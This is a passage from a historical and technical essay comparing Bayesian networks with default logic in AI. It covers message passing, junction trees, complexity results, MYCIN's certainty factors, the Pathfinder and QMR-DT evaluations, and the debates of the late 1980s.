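The message from A to B combines the testimony and the alibi but leaves out the laboratory report, because the report reached A through B. Suppose that, before the alibi, A had sent B its updated probabilities, the first of which was 0.839. B would have counted the report twice, and the probability that the first suspect held the weapon last would have risen from 0.738 to about 0.76. That would have raised the probability that he was the killer, which would have raised B's figure again. Researchers had worried that probabilistic programs would get stuck in this kind of circular updating. Pearl prevented it by storing the support from above and the support from below separately, so that no message returns evidence to the variable it came from, and updating stops once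 new evidence has crossed the network.

For yes-or-no variables, carrying a distribution across one link takes four multiplications. A chain of 20 variables has 19 links, so going from end to end takes 76 multiplications, whereas a table for the same variables would have about a million entries. In his 1982 paper, Pearl counts 2n² + mn + 2n multiplications to update a variable with n values and m children in both directions. That is 14 for a yes-or-no variable with one child, so updating the whole chain takes at most 280.

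The method works on any tree. It also works if variables have several parents, as long as there is only one path between any two variables. A processor then has to go through every combination of its parents' values, so the amount of computation depends on the size of the tables.

### Loops and the junction tree

In the pavement network, the season affects the pavement through both rain and the sprinkler, which creates a loop. Suppose that for half the year it rains every day and the sprinkler is off, and for the other half it never rains and the sprinkler is always on. The pavement is then always wet. But the messages that reach "wet" are a probability of 0.5 for rain and 0.5 for the sprinkler. Pearl's method treats the two as independent, so it calculates a probability of 0.25 that it isn't raining and the sprinkler is off, and therefore a probability of 0.75 that the pavement is wet.

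Observations can also be counted more than once. If someone slips, that evidence passes up through rain to the season and returns through the sprinkler as if it were new, much like the nine copied laboratory reports. Pearl warned that messages may circulate around such a loop indefinitely without settling on the right answer.

One of his repairs is to break the loop by assuming a value for the season. The program runs the method once for each of the four seasons, then averages the results, weighting each by the probability of that season given the evidence. If a larger network needs ten yes-or-no variables fixed to break all its loops, the program has to run the method 1,024 times.

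Another repair is to merge rain and the sprinkler into a single variable with four values. Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter (1988), in *Local Computations with Probabilities on Graphical Structures*, developed a general method based on clusters of variables. In its later form, the junction tree, it has five steps:

1. Link any two variables that have a child in common, then ignore the direction of the arrows.
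2. Add links until every loop of four or more variables has a shortcut across it.
3. Find the clusters, which are the largest groups in which every variable has a link to every other.
4. Connect the clusters in a tree, so that if two clusters share a variable, every cluster between them contains it too.
5. Pass messages between neighboring clusters. Each message is a table over the variables that the two clusters share.

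In the pavement network, step 1 links rain to the sprinkler, and this already provides the shortcut that step 2 requires. There are three clusters:

| Cluster | Entries in its table | Shared with the next cluster |
|---|---|---|
| Season, rain, sprinkler | 16 | Rain, sprinkler |
| Rain, sprinkler, wet | 8 | Wet |
| Wet, slippery | 4 | |

The message between the top two clusters now covers the four combinations of rain and sprinkler. Its values are 0.5 for rain alone, 0.5 for the sprinkler alone, and 0 for both and for neither, so the program correctly computes a probability of 1 that the pavement is wet. The three tables have a total of 28 entries, while the joint distribution has 64.

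In the published discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, K. G. Olesen and S. K. Andersen of Aalborg University pointed out that a program can build the tree once and reuse it whenever new evidence arrives. They were working on HUGIN, a general tool for such networks. The geneticist Alun Thomas complained that his field had been doing much the same calculation on family trees since the 1970s, under the name "peeling".

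The method is exact, but its running time depends on the size of the largest cluster, because a cluster of k yes-or-no variables needs a table with 2^k entries. Even a sparse graph can require large clusters. For example, 900 such variables can be arranged in a 30-by-30 grid, with arrows from each variable to the ones on its right and below it. No variable has more than two parents, so the builder has to specify at most 3,600 numbers for the whole network. But every junction tree for this grid has a cluster of at least 31 variables, which needs a table with more than two billion entries.

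The mathematician Frank Kelly, who opened the discussion, thought clusters would often be small enough. He saw a sign of this in MUNIN, a network for diagnosing nerve and muscle disorders. Other speakers were less sure. Henrion had networks in which one variable had 150 parents. In their reply, Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter agreed that it was fruitless to look for one technique for every network.

### Why no method is fast on every network

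In complexity theory, an algorithm is fast if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. NP is the class of yes-or-no questions for which a program can quickly verify a "yes" given the right evidence. The standard example is satisfiability, the question of whether some assignment of true and false to the letters in a logical formula makes it true. A problem is NP-hard if a fast algorithm for it would yield fast algorithms for every problem in NP. Nobody has found such an algorithm, and most computer scientists believe none exists, although nobody has proved it.

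In 1990 Gregory Cooper proved that exact inference in Bayesian networks is NP-hard. The proof turns a logical formula into a network. Each letter becomes a fair coin flip, and each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose probability table copies the operator's truth table. For "(a or b) and not c", the last variable is true with probability 3/4 × 1/2 = 3/8. For any formula, the last variable has a probability above zero of being true exactly when some choice of values makes the formula true, so a fast way to compute that probability would also solve satisfiability quickly. No variable needs more than two parents, so inference remains NP-hard even in networks limited to two parents per variable.

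Several related tasks are also NP-hard. *Finding MAPs for belief networks is NP-hard* proves this for finding the most probable combination of values for all the variables. Suermondt and Cooper, in *Probabilistic Inference in Multiply Connected Belief Networks Using Loop Cutsets*, prove it for choosing the best set of variables to fix when breaking loops, and give a quick method that finds a small set but not always the best one. These results concern the worst case. As *A combination of exact algorithms for inference on Bayesian belief networks* points out, Cooper's result covers networks of any shape with evidence anywhere, and some classes of network need much less computation.

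In 1993 Paul Dagum and Michael Luby proved that guaranteeing an approximate answer is also NP-hard. Suppose a program could estimate any conditional probability with an error always below 0.5, which is a very weak guarantee. Given the network for a formula, the program could treat "the formula is true" as observed and estimate the probability that a is true. The estimate must be below 0.5 if a is false in every solution, because the true probability is then 0, and above 0.5 if a is true in every solution, because the true probability is then 1. So setting a to whichever value looks more probable never rules out every solution. Repeating this for each letter finds a solution if one exists, and a quick check at the end shows whether the result is a solution.

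The networks in this argument contain tables of zeros and ones. Dagum and Luby (1997), in *An Optimal Approximation Algorithm for Bayesian-Inference*, stress that their hardness result applies to networks that may contain probabilities arbitrarily close to 0. For networks without such extreme probabilities, they give a sampling algorithm that is fast when there are few observations.

### The cost of checking for consistency

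A default reasoner has to find a set of rules to apply and check that each rule's justification is consistent with the result. In propositional logic, which has no "all" or "some", each check is a satisfiability problem.

Georg Gottlob proved in 1992 that this puts propositional default logic at the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which includes the classes Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ. Given the right evidence and instant answers to NP questions, a program could quickly verify a "yes" answer to a problem in Σ₂ᵖ or a "no" answer to a problem in Π₂ᵖ. Deciding whether a theory has an extension, or whether a conclusion is in at least one extension, is complete for Σ₂ᵖ, meaning that the problem is in the class and is as hard as any other problem in it. Deciding whether a conclusion is in every extension is complete for Π₂ᵖ.

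Reiter's normal rules guarantee that an extension exists, but Stillman's *The Complexity of Propositional Default Logics* (1992) shows that determining what the extensions contain is just as hard with normal rules. Priorities do not make it easier in general either. Rintanen's *Complexity of Prioritized Default Logics* places three versions of default logic with priorities at the second and third levels of the polynomial hierarchy, where the third level allows instant answers to second-level questions.

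Ordinary propositional deduction is only at the first level. The difference is awkward for a formalism that was meant to let programs jump to conclusions, because the program has to establish that nothing contradicts a conclusion before drawing it.

In *Hard Problems for Simple Default Logics*, Kautz and Selman (1989) looked for restrictions that would make the reasoning faster. If the facts are simple statements such as "Tweety flies" or "Tweety does not fly", and the rules combine such statements only with "and", the program can check consistency just by looking for the opposite statement. If the rules are also normal, it can find an extension quickly by applying one rule after another until no more apply, since it never has to take a conclusion back.

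Yet deciding whether a particular conclusion is in some extension is still NP-hard. Take the two rules

: a / a

: ¬a / ¬a

Suppose one default rule concludes a and another concludes ¬a. The rules conflict, so one extension contains a and another contains ¬a. Twenty such pairs, each for a different letter, produce 2^20 extensions, one for every way of assigning true and false to the 20 letters. Given a formula in those letters, a few more simple rules can derive "the formula is true" in exactly those extensions whose assignment makes it true. The difficulty comes from choosing between conflicting rules, even when each rule is trivial to apply.

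### What worst cases can and cannot explain

Worst-case complexity cannot explain why researchers moved from default logic to networks, because exact inference in networks is at least as hard in the worst case as propositional default reasoning. NP is at the first level of the polynomial hierarchy and default logic is at the second, but "NP-hard" only means at least as hard as NP, and exact inference is probably a good deal harder. The network for "(a or b) and not c" gives a probability of 3/8, so three of the eight combinations of values make the formula true. Exact inference therefore counts the solutions, which is more than detecting whether there is one. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a program with instant answers to such counting questions could quickly solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy, including Gottlob's.

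A better explanation would have to come from the problems people had in practice. Someone building a network can construct a junction tree before anyone asks a question, see how big its clusters are, and simplify the graph if they are too big. Network users had this measure of structure from 1988, and researchers later looked for similar ones in nonmonotonic logics.

If the clusters are too big, a program can estimate the answer by sampling. In each round, it picks a season at random according to the seasons' probabilities, then picks whether it rains given that season, and so on down the graph. After 10,000 rounds, the proportion in which the pavement is wet is usually within 0.01 of the true probability, however many variables there are. Observations make sampling less efficient, because the program has to discard every round that doesn't match them. If the observation has a probability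 of one in a thousand, the program needs about ten million rounds to keep 10,000.

Pearl described an alternative that keeps the observed variables fixed. The program visits each of the other variables in turn and draws a new value for it at random, given the current values of its parents, its children and its children's other parents. Every round is used, but the process can take a very long time to settle. In the pavement example where the season determines everything, a program that starts with rain in the rainy half of the year will stay there and report that it always rains, because the season has to match the current rain and the rain has to match the current season.

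In *A Randomized Approximation Algorithm for Probabilistic Inference on Bayesian Belief Networks*, Chavez and Cooper presented a sampling method that they described as efficient in many circumstances. In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks*, Dagum and Chavez (1993) identified probabilities close to zero as a particular problem for such methods. Even determining whether any finite number of samples would be enough can be NP-hard, since that depends on whether the probability is zero.

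A program can also run Pearl's message passing on a graph with loops, with no guarantee that the answers will be right. Kelly suggested something like this in the discussion of Lauritzen and Spiegelhalter's paper, because similar approximations had worked well in statistical physics and in modelling communication networks. The most striking success was in error-correcting codes, which add redundant bits to a message so that the receiver can recover it from a noisy signal. In 1993 Claude Berrou and colleagues introduced turbo codes, which came much closer to the theoretical limit on reliable communication than earlier practical codes. Five years later, Robert McEliece, David MacKay and Jung-Fu Cheng showed that the procedure for decoding turbo codes was Pearl's algorithm running on a graph with loops.

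Decoding is a favorable case. The loops are mostly long, so evidence has usually weakened by the time it returns to where it started. The receiver also needs to know only which value of each bit is more probable, so an overconfident answer does no harm if it is on the right side of 0.5, whereas a doctor deciding whether to operate may need the probability itself. Networks were already the leading framework by 1998, so this discovery can't have made them popular.

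Default reasoning also had methods that needed less computation. One was System Z, which doesn't require choosing between extensions. It sorts n rules in at most n rounds and tests only the remaining rules in each round, so it needs at most n(n + 1)/2 consistency tests. For 1,000 rules, that is at most 500,500 tests, which is manageable if each rule is simple enough to test quickly. Solvers for answer set programming, a close relative of default logic, later handled many large problems despite the difficulty of the worst case.

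Default logic lacked an obvious way to approximate an answer. A sampling program that stops early still produces an estimate, often with a rough measure of the likely error. A default reasoner can also stop before it finishes checking for consistency and assert its conclusion provisionally, but the logic provides no measure of how likely the rest of the check is to overturn that conclusion.

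## Obtaining the numbers and testing the systems

MYCIN, a program that Edward Shortliffe, Bruce Buchanan and colleagues developed at Stanford in the 1970s to diagnose bacterial infections, used numbers years before there were Bayesian networks to put them in. Each of its rules led from evidence to a hypothesis and had a certainty factor, a number from −1 to 1 for how much the evidence should change one's belief in the hypothesis. If two rules supported the same hypothesis with factors x and y, MYCIN combined them into

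x + y − xy

Suppose a gram-positive stain supports *Staphylococcus* with a factor of 0.5, and growth in clumps supports it with a factor of 0.6. The combined factor is 0.5 + 0.6 − (0.5 × 0.6) = 0.8. The stain moves the factor halfway from 0 to 1, which represents certainty, and the clumps add 60 per cent of the remainder. The order of the findings does not affect the result, which never exceeds 1.

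When two certainty factors have opposite signs, MYCIN divides their sum by 1 minus the smaller absolute value. *Probabilistic Interpretations for MYCIN's Certainty Factors* (Heckerman, 1986) gives the example of someone who likes parties, which supports "extrovert" with 0.8, and also likes backpacking alone, which counts against it with −0.5. The combined factor is 0.3/0.5 = 0.6. If being an extrovert supports "does social work" with 0.4, MYCIN multiplies 0.6 by 0.4 and gets 0.24. But if we know only about the backpacking, MYCIN replaces the −0.5 with 0 before multiplying, so it draws no conclusion about social work, even if introverts are less likely to do it.

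### What the formula assumes

Shortliffe and Buchanan originally defined a positive factor as the share of the remaining distance to 1 that a probability moves. A factor of 0.7 therefore raises a probability of 0.4 by 70 per cent of the distance to 1, to 0.82. A negative factor moves the probability towards 0 in the same way, so a factor of −0.5 then lowers it to 0.41. If the negative factor comes first, the probability falls to 0.2 and then rises to 0.76. MYCIN's formula did not fit this definition, because it combines the two factors into a single factor of 0.4 in either order, which would raise the original probability to 0.64.

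Heckerman dropped the definition and kept the properties that the factors were supposed to have, such as not depending on the order of the evidence. He then worked out which probabilistic quantities had these properties. They all turned out to be versions of the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. If λ is the likelihood ratio of a supporting finding, we can set

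x = 1 − 1/λ

and MYCIN's formula is then exactly what we get by multiplying likelihood ratios. A ratio of 2 gives a factor of 0.5, and a ratio of 2.5 gives 0.6. Their product is 5, which gives 0.8, as before.

Multiplying likelihood ratios is correct if the findings are conditionally independent given the hypothesis and given its negation. Nobody writing a MYCIN rule had to state either assumption. Shortliffe and Buchanan wanted each rule to be usable whatever other information the program had, and Heckerman showed that this amounts to making both assumptions.

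The assumption that pieces of evidence are independent given that the hypothesis is false is especially hard to justify. "Not *Staphylococcus*" covers many other organisms, and among these the stain is a clue to which one is present, and so to whether it grows in clumps. Heckerman concluded that certainty factors should not be used for sets of more than two hypotheses of which exactly one is true, and MYCIN had such sets. MYCIN's developers had also asked experts vague questions, such as how strongly the evidence confirmed the hypothesis. The experts' answers were roughly probabilities of the hypothesis given the evidence, but the formula required changes in belief.

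Yet MYCIN performed as well as specialists in infectious diseases. Gregory Cooper and William Clancey found that its performance did not depend strongly on the values of its certainty factors. Heckerman suggested that the exact treatment of uncertainty might not have been critical to this program. If that were true of diagnosis in general, the advantages of a Bayesian network would matter little in practice.

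### Asking an expert

Heckerman tested this with Pathfinder, a program for diagnosing diseases of the lymph nodes from what a pathologist sees under the microscope. The numbers came from one specialist, Bharat Nathwani. *Probabilistic Similarity Networks* (Heckerman, 1991) describes two versions. Pathfinder III treated all findings as independent given the disease, an assumption known as simple Bayes. Pathfinder IV was a Bayesian network with arrows between findings that Nathwani judged dependent.

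The two men first tried and failed to draw the whole network directly. Heckerman then asked Nathwani to compare two similar diseases at a time and say which findings helped tell them apart and how those findings depended on one another. A program merged the resulting small graphs into one.

Nathwani reduced the number of probabilities by sorting the diseases into groups for each finding and giving one set of probabilities per group. The presence of dead cells, for example, depends on how aggressive a disease is, so equally aggressive diseases could share the same probabilities. For another finding, five groups covered all 63 diseases.

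| | Pathfinder III | Pathfinder IV |
|---|---|---|
| Diseases | 60 | 63 |
| Findings | 112 | 108 |
| Hours spent on the lists and the graph | 8 | 43 |
| Probabilities the program needs | 16,620 | 74,854 |
| Probabilities Nathwani gave | 16,620 | 13,736 |
| Hours spent on the probabilities | 35–40 | 39 |

The network thus needed 4.5 times as many probabilities, but Nathwani spent about as long on them, giving one roughly every ten seconds. This supports Pearl's claim that people can supply the numbers a network needs, although Heckerman had trained Nathwani in judging probabilities, and Nathwani could rarely reproduce a number to more than one significant figure. He also spent over eight hours checking the independences implied by the merged graph, which he called "quite painful". He had to check them because Heckerman had proved the merging method sound only for networks with no probabilities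 of 0, and Pathfinder had many.

Another way to get numbers is to convert existing ones. The Quick Medical Reference (QMR), a program for internal medicine that grew out of INTERNIST-1, had a knowledge base that took 25 person-years to build. According to *Search-based Methods to Bound Diagnostic Probabilities in Very Large Belief Nets* (1991), it included a score from 1 to 5 for how often patients with a given disease have a given finding. Shwe and Cooper report in *An Empirical Analysis of Likelihood-Weighting Simulation on a Large, Multiply-Connected Belief Network* (1990) that a group at Stanford consulted Randy Miller, one of QMR's main developers, to turn these scores into probabilities. The resulting network, QMR-DT, had 534 diseases, 4,040 findings and 40,740 arrows, by the count in *Problem Formulation as the Reduction of a Decision Model* (1990).

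### Learning from records

If there are enough records, a program can fill in the tables by counting. To estimate the probability that the pavement is wet when it rains and the sprinkler is off, it calculates the proportion of recorded days with those conditions on which the pavement was wet.

Choosing the graph is harder, partly because there are so many. Five variables allow 29,281 graphs without cycles, and ten allow about 4 × 10^18. In 1992 Gregory Cooper and Edward Herskovits published a way to score a graph by how probable it makes the data, averaged over all the numbers its tables could contain. For a yes-or-no variable without parents that was "yes" in a cases and "no" in b cases, this probability is

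a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

where a! is the product of the whole numbers from 1 to a. If the variable has parents, the program computes the same expression for each combination of their values and multiplies the results.

Suppose a pavement was slippery on five of ten days. Without a parent, the score is 5! × 5!/11!, or 1/2,772. Suppose also that five of the days had frost, and "frost" is added as a parent. If the pavement was slippery on exactly those five days, each group scores 5! × 0!/6! = 1/6, so the product is 1/36 and the arrow makes the data 77 times more probable. If it was slippery on three of the frosty days and two of the others, each group scores 1/60 and the product is 1/3,600. This is lower than the score without the arrow, so the method leaves the arrow out. It needs no separate penalty for unnecessary arrows, because a larger table spreads its probability over more possible sets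 of data.

Cooper and Herskovits's program took an ordering of the variables from the user. It started each variable with no parents and kept adding whichever earlier variable raised the score most, stopping when no addition raised it. They tested the program on 10,000 cases generated from ALARM, a network of 37 variables for monitoring patients under anesthesia. It found 45 of the 46 arrows and added one that was not in the original. This was a good result, but the program had been given the correct ordering, which determined the direction of every arrow.

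David Heckerman, Dan Geiger and David Chickering combined expert judgment with data in 1995. In their method, an expert supplies a network and says how many cases it should count as. Suppose the expert puts the probability of an event at 0.9 and counts this estimate as ten observations. If the event then happens in 20 of 40 recorded cases, the estimate becomes (9 + 20)/(10 + 40) = 0.58. Their score also treats two graphs equally if they imply the same independence relations.

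Language models are a more recent source. In *Extracting Probabilistic Knowledge from Large Language Models for Bayesian Network Parameterization* (2025), Aliakbar Nafar and colleagues used them to estimate the conditional probabilities in 80 published networks. The estimates were better than random or uniform tables, and the paper proposes using them in place of an expert's when data are scarce. But random and uniform tables are easy to beat, and a model may have seen some of the published networks during training.

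### Three formulas with the same numbers

The early tests of Pathfinder kept the numbers fixed and changed how the program combined them. Heckerman (1988), in *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods*, recalls that his group once replaced the program's formula without telling Nathwani, who noticed after a few cases and was delighted with the improvement. Heckerman then ran a formal comparison of three methods, none of which was a full Bayesian network:

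- **Simple Bayes** multiplies each disease's prior probability by the probabilities of the findings given that disease, then rescales the results to add up to 1.
- **Odds-likelihood** updates each disease separately with likelihood ratios, much as MYCIN did, and rescales at the end.
- **Naive Dempster–Shafer** takes the probability of the disease given each finding alone and combines these with MYCIN's formula x + y − xy. The name comes from a theory of evidence that inspired it.

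A trainee pathologist recorded the findings in 26 difficult cases that other hospitals had referred to Nathwani. Heckerman dropped two cases because Nathwani found the recorded findings confusing and two of the methods gave every disease a probability of 0. For the other 24, Nathwani rated each method's output from 0 to 10 without being told which method had produced it.

Heckerman also wanted to know how much the differences would matter to a patient. He asked Nathwani to imagine having each disease and receiving each possible diagnosis, and to say what risk of immediate death he would accept to avoid that situation. The risk was measured in micromorts, each a one-in-a-million chance of death. The reference diagnosis was the best one according to Nathwani's own probabilities for the same list of findings.

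| Method | Mean rating | Cases with the reference diagnosis | Average loss in micromorts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple Bayes | 8.52 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Odds-likelihood | 7.33 | 17 of 24 | 831 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer | 0.03 | 12 of 24 | 10,587 |

Using the naive Dempster–Shafer method instead of simple Bayes was therefore about as bad for a patient as an extra 1 per cent risk of death. Heckerman suspected that the main reason was how the method handled evidence against a disease. A finding that rules a disease out contributes 0 to x + y − xy, which leaves the disease's score unchanged. The result is weak evidence about Dempster–Shafer theory itself, since Heckerman describes the method as the work of novices.

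The odds-likelihood method has a subtler fault, which a version of Heckerman's example shows. Suppose three diseases start out equally likely, and each of ten findings has a probability of 0.8 under the first disease, 0.6 under the second and 0.2 under the third. If all ten findings are present, simple Bayes gives the first disease a probability of about 0.95. The odds-likelihood method compares each finding's probability under one disease with its average probability under the other two. Since 0.6 is more than the average of 0.8 and 0.2, every finding also counts in favor of the second disease. After rescaling, the first disease has a probability of about 0.57 and the second about 0.43.

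This vagueness sometimes helped. Nathwani preferred the odds-likelihood answer in five of the 24 cases. Heckerman attributes this to dependence among some findings, which led both methods to count the same evidence more than once. In his account, the double counting made simple Bayes overconfident, but the fault in the odds-likelihood method partly cancelled the error.

### A network against independent findings

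Pathfinder IV represented these dependencies explicitly. Heckerman compared it with Pathfinder III on 53 referred cases, with a community pathologist entering the findings. Nathwani again rated the answers without knowing which program had produced them. The network's mean rating was 8.94, against 7.99 for the simpler program. Randomly shuffling the ratings would produce a difference this extreme with a probability of 0.007.

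Heckerman looked for the causes of every difference of more than 1.5 points. The network was better by that much in 12 cases and worse in three. In three of the 12, the pathologist had observed findings that depended on each other, which the network was designed to handle. In five others, the arrows helped indirectly by improving the numbers, because Nathwani had found it easier to judge the color of a cell when he could assume what type of cell it was. Grouping the diseases contributed in four cases. In two, the network did better because Nathwani had learned more about the diseases since building Pathfinder III.

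So the gain of about one point was not all due to the network formalism. Nathwani judged the answers and had also supplied the knowledge for both programs, so the ratings measure how well each program reproduced his opinion. In a separate study, Heckerman scored the programs against the patients' actual diseases and found no difference between them. He attributed this to the pathologist's mistakes in recognizing findings, which were large enough to hide a difference. If he was right, training pathologists to recognize findings might help a hospital more than improving the network. Heckerman still concluded that the network was well worth the extra 40 or so hours, based on a comparison that weighed the consequences of misdiagnosis.

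### Several diseases at once

Pathfinder could assume that each patient had only one disease, which is reasonable for a single piece of lymph node but not for internal medicine. QMR-DT allows any combination of diseases, each of which can independently produce a finding (a noisy-OR).

*Diagnosis of Multiple Faults* (Heckerman and Shwe, 1993) compared QMR-DT with simple Bayes and with a model equivalent to MYCIN's formula. All three used probabilities from QMR-DT. They were tested on 20 difficult cases from the *American Journal of Medicine*, with diagnoses established at autopsy. QMR-DT agreed best with these diagnoses overall, although simple Bayes did better in some cases with a single disease.

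The first patient had four diseases, and QMR-DT gave five diseases a probability above 0.5. Of the 50 diseases that QMR-DT ranked highest, the MYCIN-like model gave 43 a probability above 0.5, and simple Bayes gave none. Simple Bayes must divide a total probability of 1 among all the diseases, so it cannot give high probabilities to four of them. The MYCIN-like model lacks explaining away, so every disease that could cause the patient's fever stays probable even after one is confirmed.

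QMR-DT still made serious mistakes. In three of the 20 cases, it ranked the patient's actual disease 74th, 116th and 212th. It also took up to three hours per case on a desktop computer of the time, while the other models took less than a second.

In 1989 *A Tractable Inference Algorithm for Diagnosing Multiple Diseases* suggested that QMR-DT might significantly outperform the original QMR, but in 1991 Blackford Middleton and colleagues found that the two performed comparably. This was a respectable result for a direct translation, since QMR-DT did not use QMR's information about links between diseases, but it was not evidence that probabilities produced better diagnoses than QMR's hand-made scores.

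### How wrong the numbers can be

In the mid-1990s, Malcolm Pradhan, Max Henrion and colleagues added noise to the probabilities in three networks for diagnosing liver and bile diseases, which had 42, 146 and 245 variables. *Why Is Diagnosis Using Belief Networks Insensitive to Imprecision In Probabilities?* (Henrion, Pradhan and colleagues, 1996) summarizes the experiment. At the lowest noise level, a typical error multiplied or divided the odds by ten, which turns a probability of 0.8 into 0.98 or 0.29. At the highest level, it multiplied or divided the odds by a thousand. The experiment took 291,200 runs, using 273 versions of the networks and a large set of simulated patients.

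The measure was the average probability that a network gave to the true state of each disease in a patient, whether present or absent. This average fell as the noise increased, but only modestly for such large errors. Noise in the probabilities linking diseases to findings lowered it most, and made the networks more likely to miss diseases that were present.

One reason for the small effect is that strong evidence often pushes the correct probability close to 0 or 1, where even a large change in the odds barely changes the probability. Another is that the measure, the average probability given to the truth, can miss errors that average out. Suppose the right probability of a disease is 0.7. A program that always answers 0.7 gives the truth an average probability of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58. A program that answers 1 or 0.4 at random, with equal chance, gets the same average.

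Those two programs are not equally useful. In Darwiche's example of catching a $40 bird, the $30 method is better if the bird flies with probability above two thirds. At 0.7, the first program always chooses the $30 method and gains $10. The second program chooses the $10 method half the time, and that method gains only $9 on average, so the program's expected gain is $9.50. The loss is small, but the experiment's measure would not detect it. Henrion and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can reward noisy answers.

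The experiment also tested errors in the numbers alone. The simulated patients came from the full network, and the three smaller networks were taken from it, so their arrows were largely correct. The authors concluded that identifying the right diseases, findings and connections matters more than precise probabilities, and warned that networks for prediction might be more sensitive than networks for diagnosis. An expert's estimate of "about 0.8" may therefore be good enough, which considerably weakens McCarthy and Hayes's objection. But a missing arrow can do harm even when every number is right, as in the example of the ten laboratory reports that were really one.

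### Tests of default reasoning

If rough numbers are good enough, the ranks that Goldszmidt and Pearl used for default reasoning might be too. Each rank is a whole number that represents a probability's order of magnitude. With ε = 0.1, for example, any probability between 0.01 and 0.1 becomes rank 1. Two studies from 1994 tried these ranks in networks for diagnosing why a car won't start.

*An Experimental Comparison of Numerical and Qualitative Probabilistic Reasoning* (Henrion, Provan and colleagues, 1994) compared ranks with full probabilities on 116 artificial cases. The two methods did almost equally well. Both gave the true fault an average probability of about 0.15 with one finding and about 0.47 with ten. The faults were very rare, with an average prior probability of 0.00036. When the experimenters raised this average, the two methods stayed close up to about 0.03, above which the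 ranks did much worse. One would expect this, because the justification for using ranks assumes that exceptions are extremely rare.

Darwiche and Goldszmidt (1994), in *On the Relation between Kappa Calculus and Probabilistic Reasoning*, compared how faults were ordered by kappa rank and by probability for eight combinations of symptoms. With ε = 0.2, the orders agreed, apart from ties in the ranks. With the coarser ranks produced by ε = 0.02, the leading fault changed in three of the eight cases. In all three, the fuel gauge read empty. An empty tank was the most probable fault, as any driver would expect, but the fuel pump came first in the ranking.

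These tests come closest to comparing networks with default reasoning, but the comparison is still loose. The experimenters started with a finished Bayesian network and made its numbers coarser, so nobody had to write default rules or deal with conflicts between them. Henrion and colleagues say they were not evaluating the ranks as a nonmonotonic logic.

Tests of default logic on real cases are hard to find. Researchers mostly judged nonmonotonic logics on small examples with an agreed answer, such as Tweety and the Yale shooting problem. In 1989 Vladimir Lifschitz published a list of such examples as benchmarks. These examples are useful for exposing wrong inferences, but they cannot show how often a program would be right about patients or machines. The medical tests compare numerical methods with one another, so they do not show how a default theory would have performed.

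Someone could have made such a comparison by asking Nathwani for default rules as well as probabilities, running both programs on the same 53 cases and counting the correct diagnoses. Default logic would probably have done poorly on lymph nodes, since many findings are typical of several diseases. The rules would have produced many extensions, and a pathologist would still have wanted to know which was the most likely. The results for ranks suggest that a carefully written set of defaults might have done nearly as well as a network at diagnosing a car whose possible faults are all rare.

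## How far the shift went, and why

There was no direct contest between networks and default logic, so something else must have persuaded AI researchers to adopt networks. Some of the usual explanations rely on developments that came too late to have started the shift.

### The debate of 1985 to 1988

The supporters of probability began as outsiders. In July 1985 they held their own meeting in Los Angeles, recorded in Kanal and Lemmer's *Proceedings of the First Conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence (1985)*. According to Parsons's *Uncertainty in artificial intelligence* (1994), they felt the rest of the field was not giving probability a fair hearing. Most AI researchers still thought probability required too much computation and data. ML Anthology's *UAI 1985* lists 37 papers from the meeting, including one by Pearl and one by Marvin Cohen on nonmonotonic reasoning about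 probabilistic assumptions.

Cheeseman argued in *In Defense of Probability* (1985) that AI's many schemes for handling uncertainty were unnecessary because probability was enough. He also thought that default logic was better understood in probabilistic terms. In 1988 the journal *Computational Intelligence* printed another of his papers, "An inquiry into computer understanding", with 22 commentaries and a rejoinder (dblp, *Computational Intelligence, Volume 4*). Their titles range from "In praise of Bayes" to "Cheeseman: a travesty of truth". The contributors included Hayes, McDermott and Pearl, as well as Lotfi Zadeh, who invented fuzzy logic, and Glenn Shafer, who helped create the Dempster–Shafer theory of evidence. Default logic was thus only one of several alternatives to probability under discussion.

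Meanwhile, the logicians were arguing among themselves. In "A critique of pure reason" (1987), Drew McDermott, who had helped found nonmonotonic logic and co-published the Yale shooting problem, attacked the program of writing down common-sense knowledge in logic first and deciding later how a machine should use it. He mainly objected that too little of human reasoning is deduction. For example, someone who sees an empty soda cup and works out how it got there is guessing at a cause that the facts do not logically imply.

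John McCarthy responded in his unpublished *Notes on McDermott's Critique of Pure Reason* (1986). He agreed that the soda cup required something besides deduction, but thought deduction was still essential to the inference. He pointed out that formal work on defaults was less than ten years old, and that his group had already produced two formalisms that gave the right answer to the shooting problem. He called logic "the only game in town", and predicted that anyone who built a rival capable of expressing general common-sense knowledge would end up reintroducing most of logic.

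Other replies were more sympathetic to McDermott. Bobrow and Stefik (1987), in *Searching Beyond Reason*, thought he had understated the problems with logic. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, largely agreed with him and proposed treating inference as an action, which can be rational or irrational given what the reasoner wants. A default is then a preference for making a certain assumption. On this view, the case for assuming that Tweety flies can depend on both how many birds fly and what the assumption is useful for.

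Neither McCarthy nor Doyle suggested replacing logic with probability. By Doyle's account, McDermott didn't either, and had concluded that researchers could only start programming. So McDermott, who had been an important supporter of nonmonotonic logic, had abandoned it by 1987 without switching to Bayesian networks.

### When the rest of AI took notice

The logicians did not exclude Bayesian networks. Pearl's 1986 paper on building and updating them appeared in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* with the note "Recommended by Patrick Hayes". In their 1969 paper, McCarthy and Hayes had opposed attaching a probability to every sentence.

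Networks nevertheless spread slowly at first. Charniak (1991) wrote that they had become popular among AI researchers who worked on probability and uncertainty, but had "not spread much beyond the research community responsible for them". He thought this was probably because the ideas were hard to understand. Parsons, who was not a probabilist, attended the 1993 Uncertainty in AI conference, which received 125 submissions, accepted 56 and drew 151 people from 16 countries. He thought the two sides had agreed by the end of the 1980s to respect each other's views, but the probabilists he overheard seemed to think that everyone now accepted probability as the only real method.

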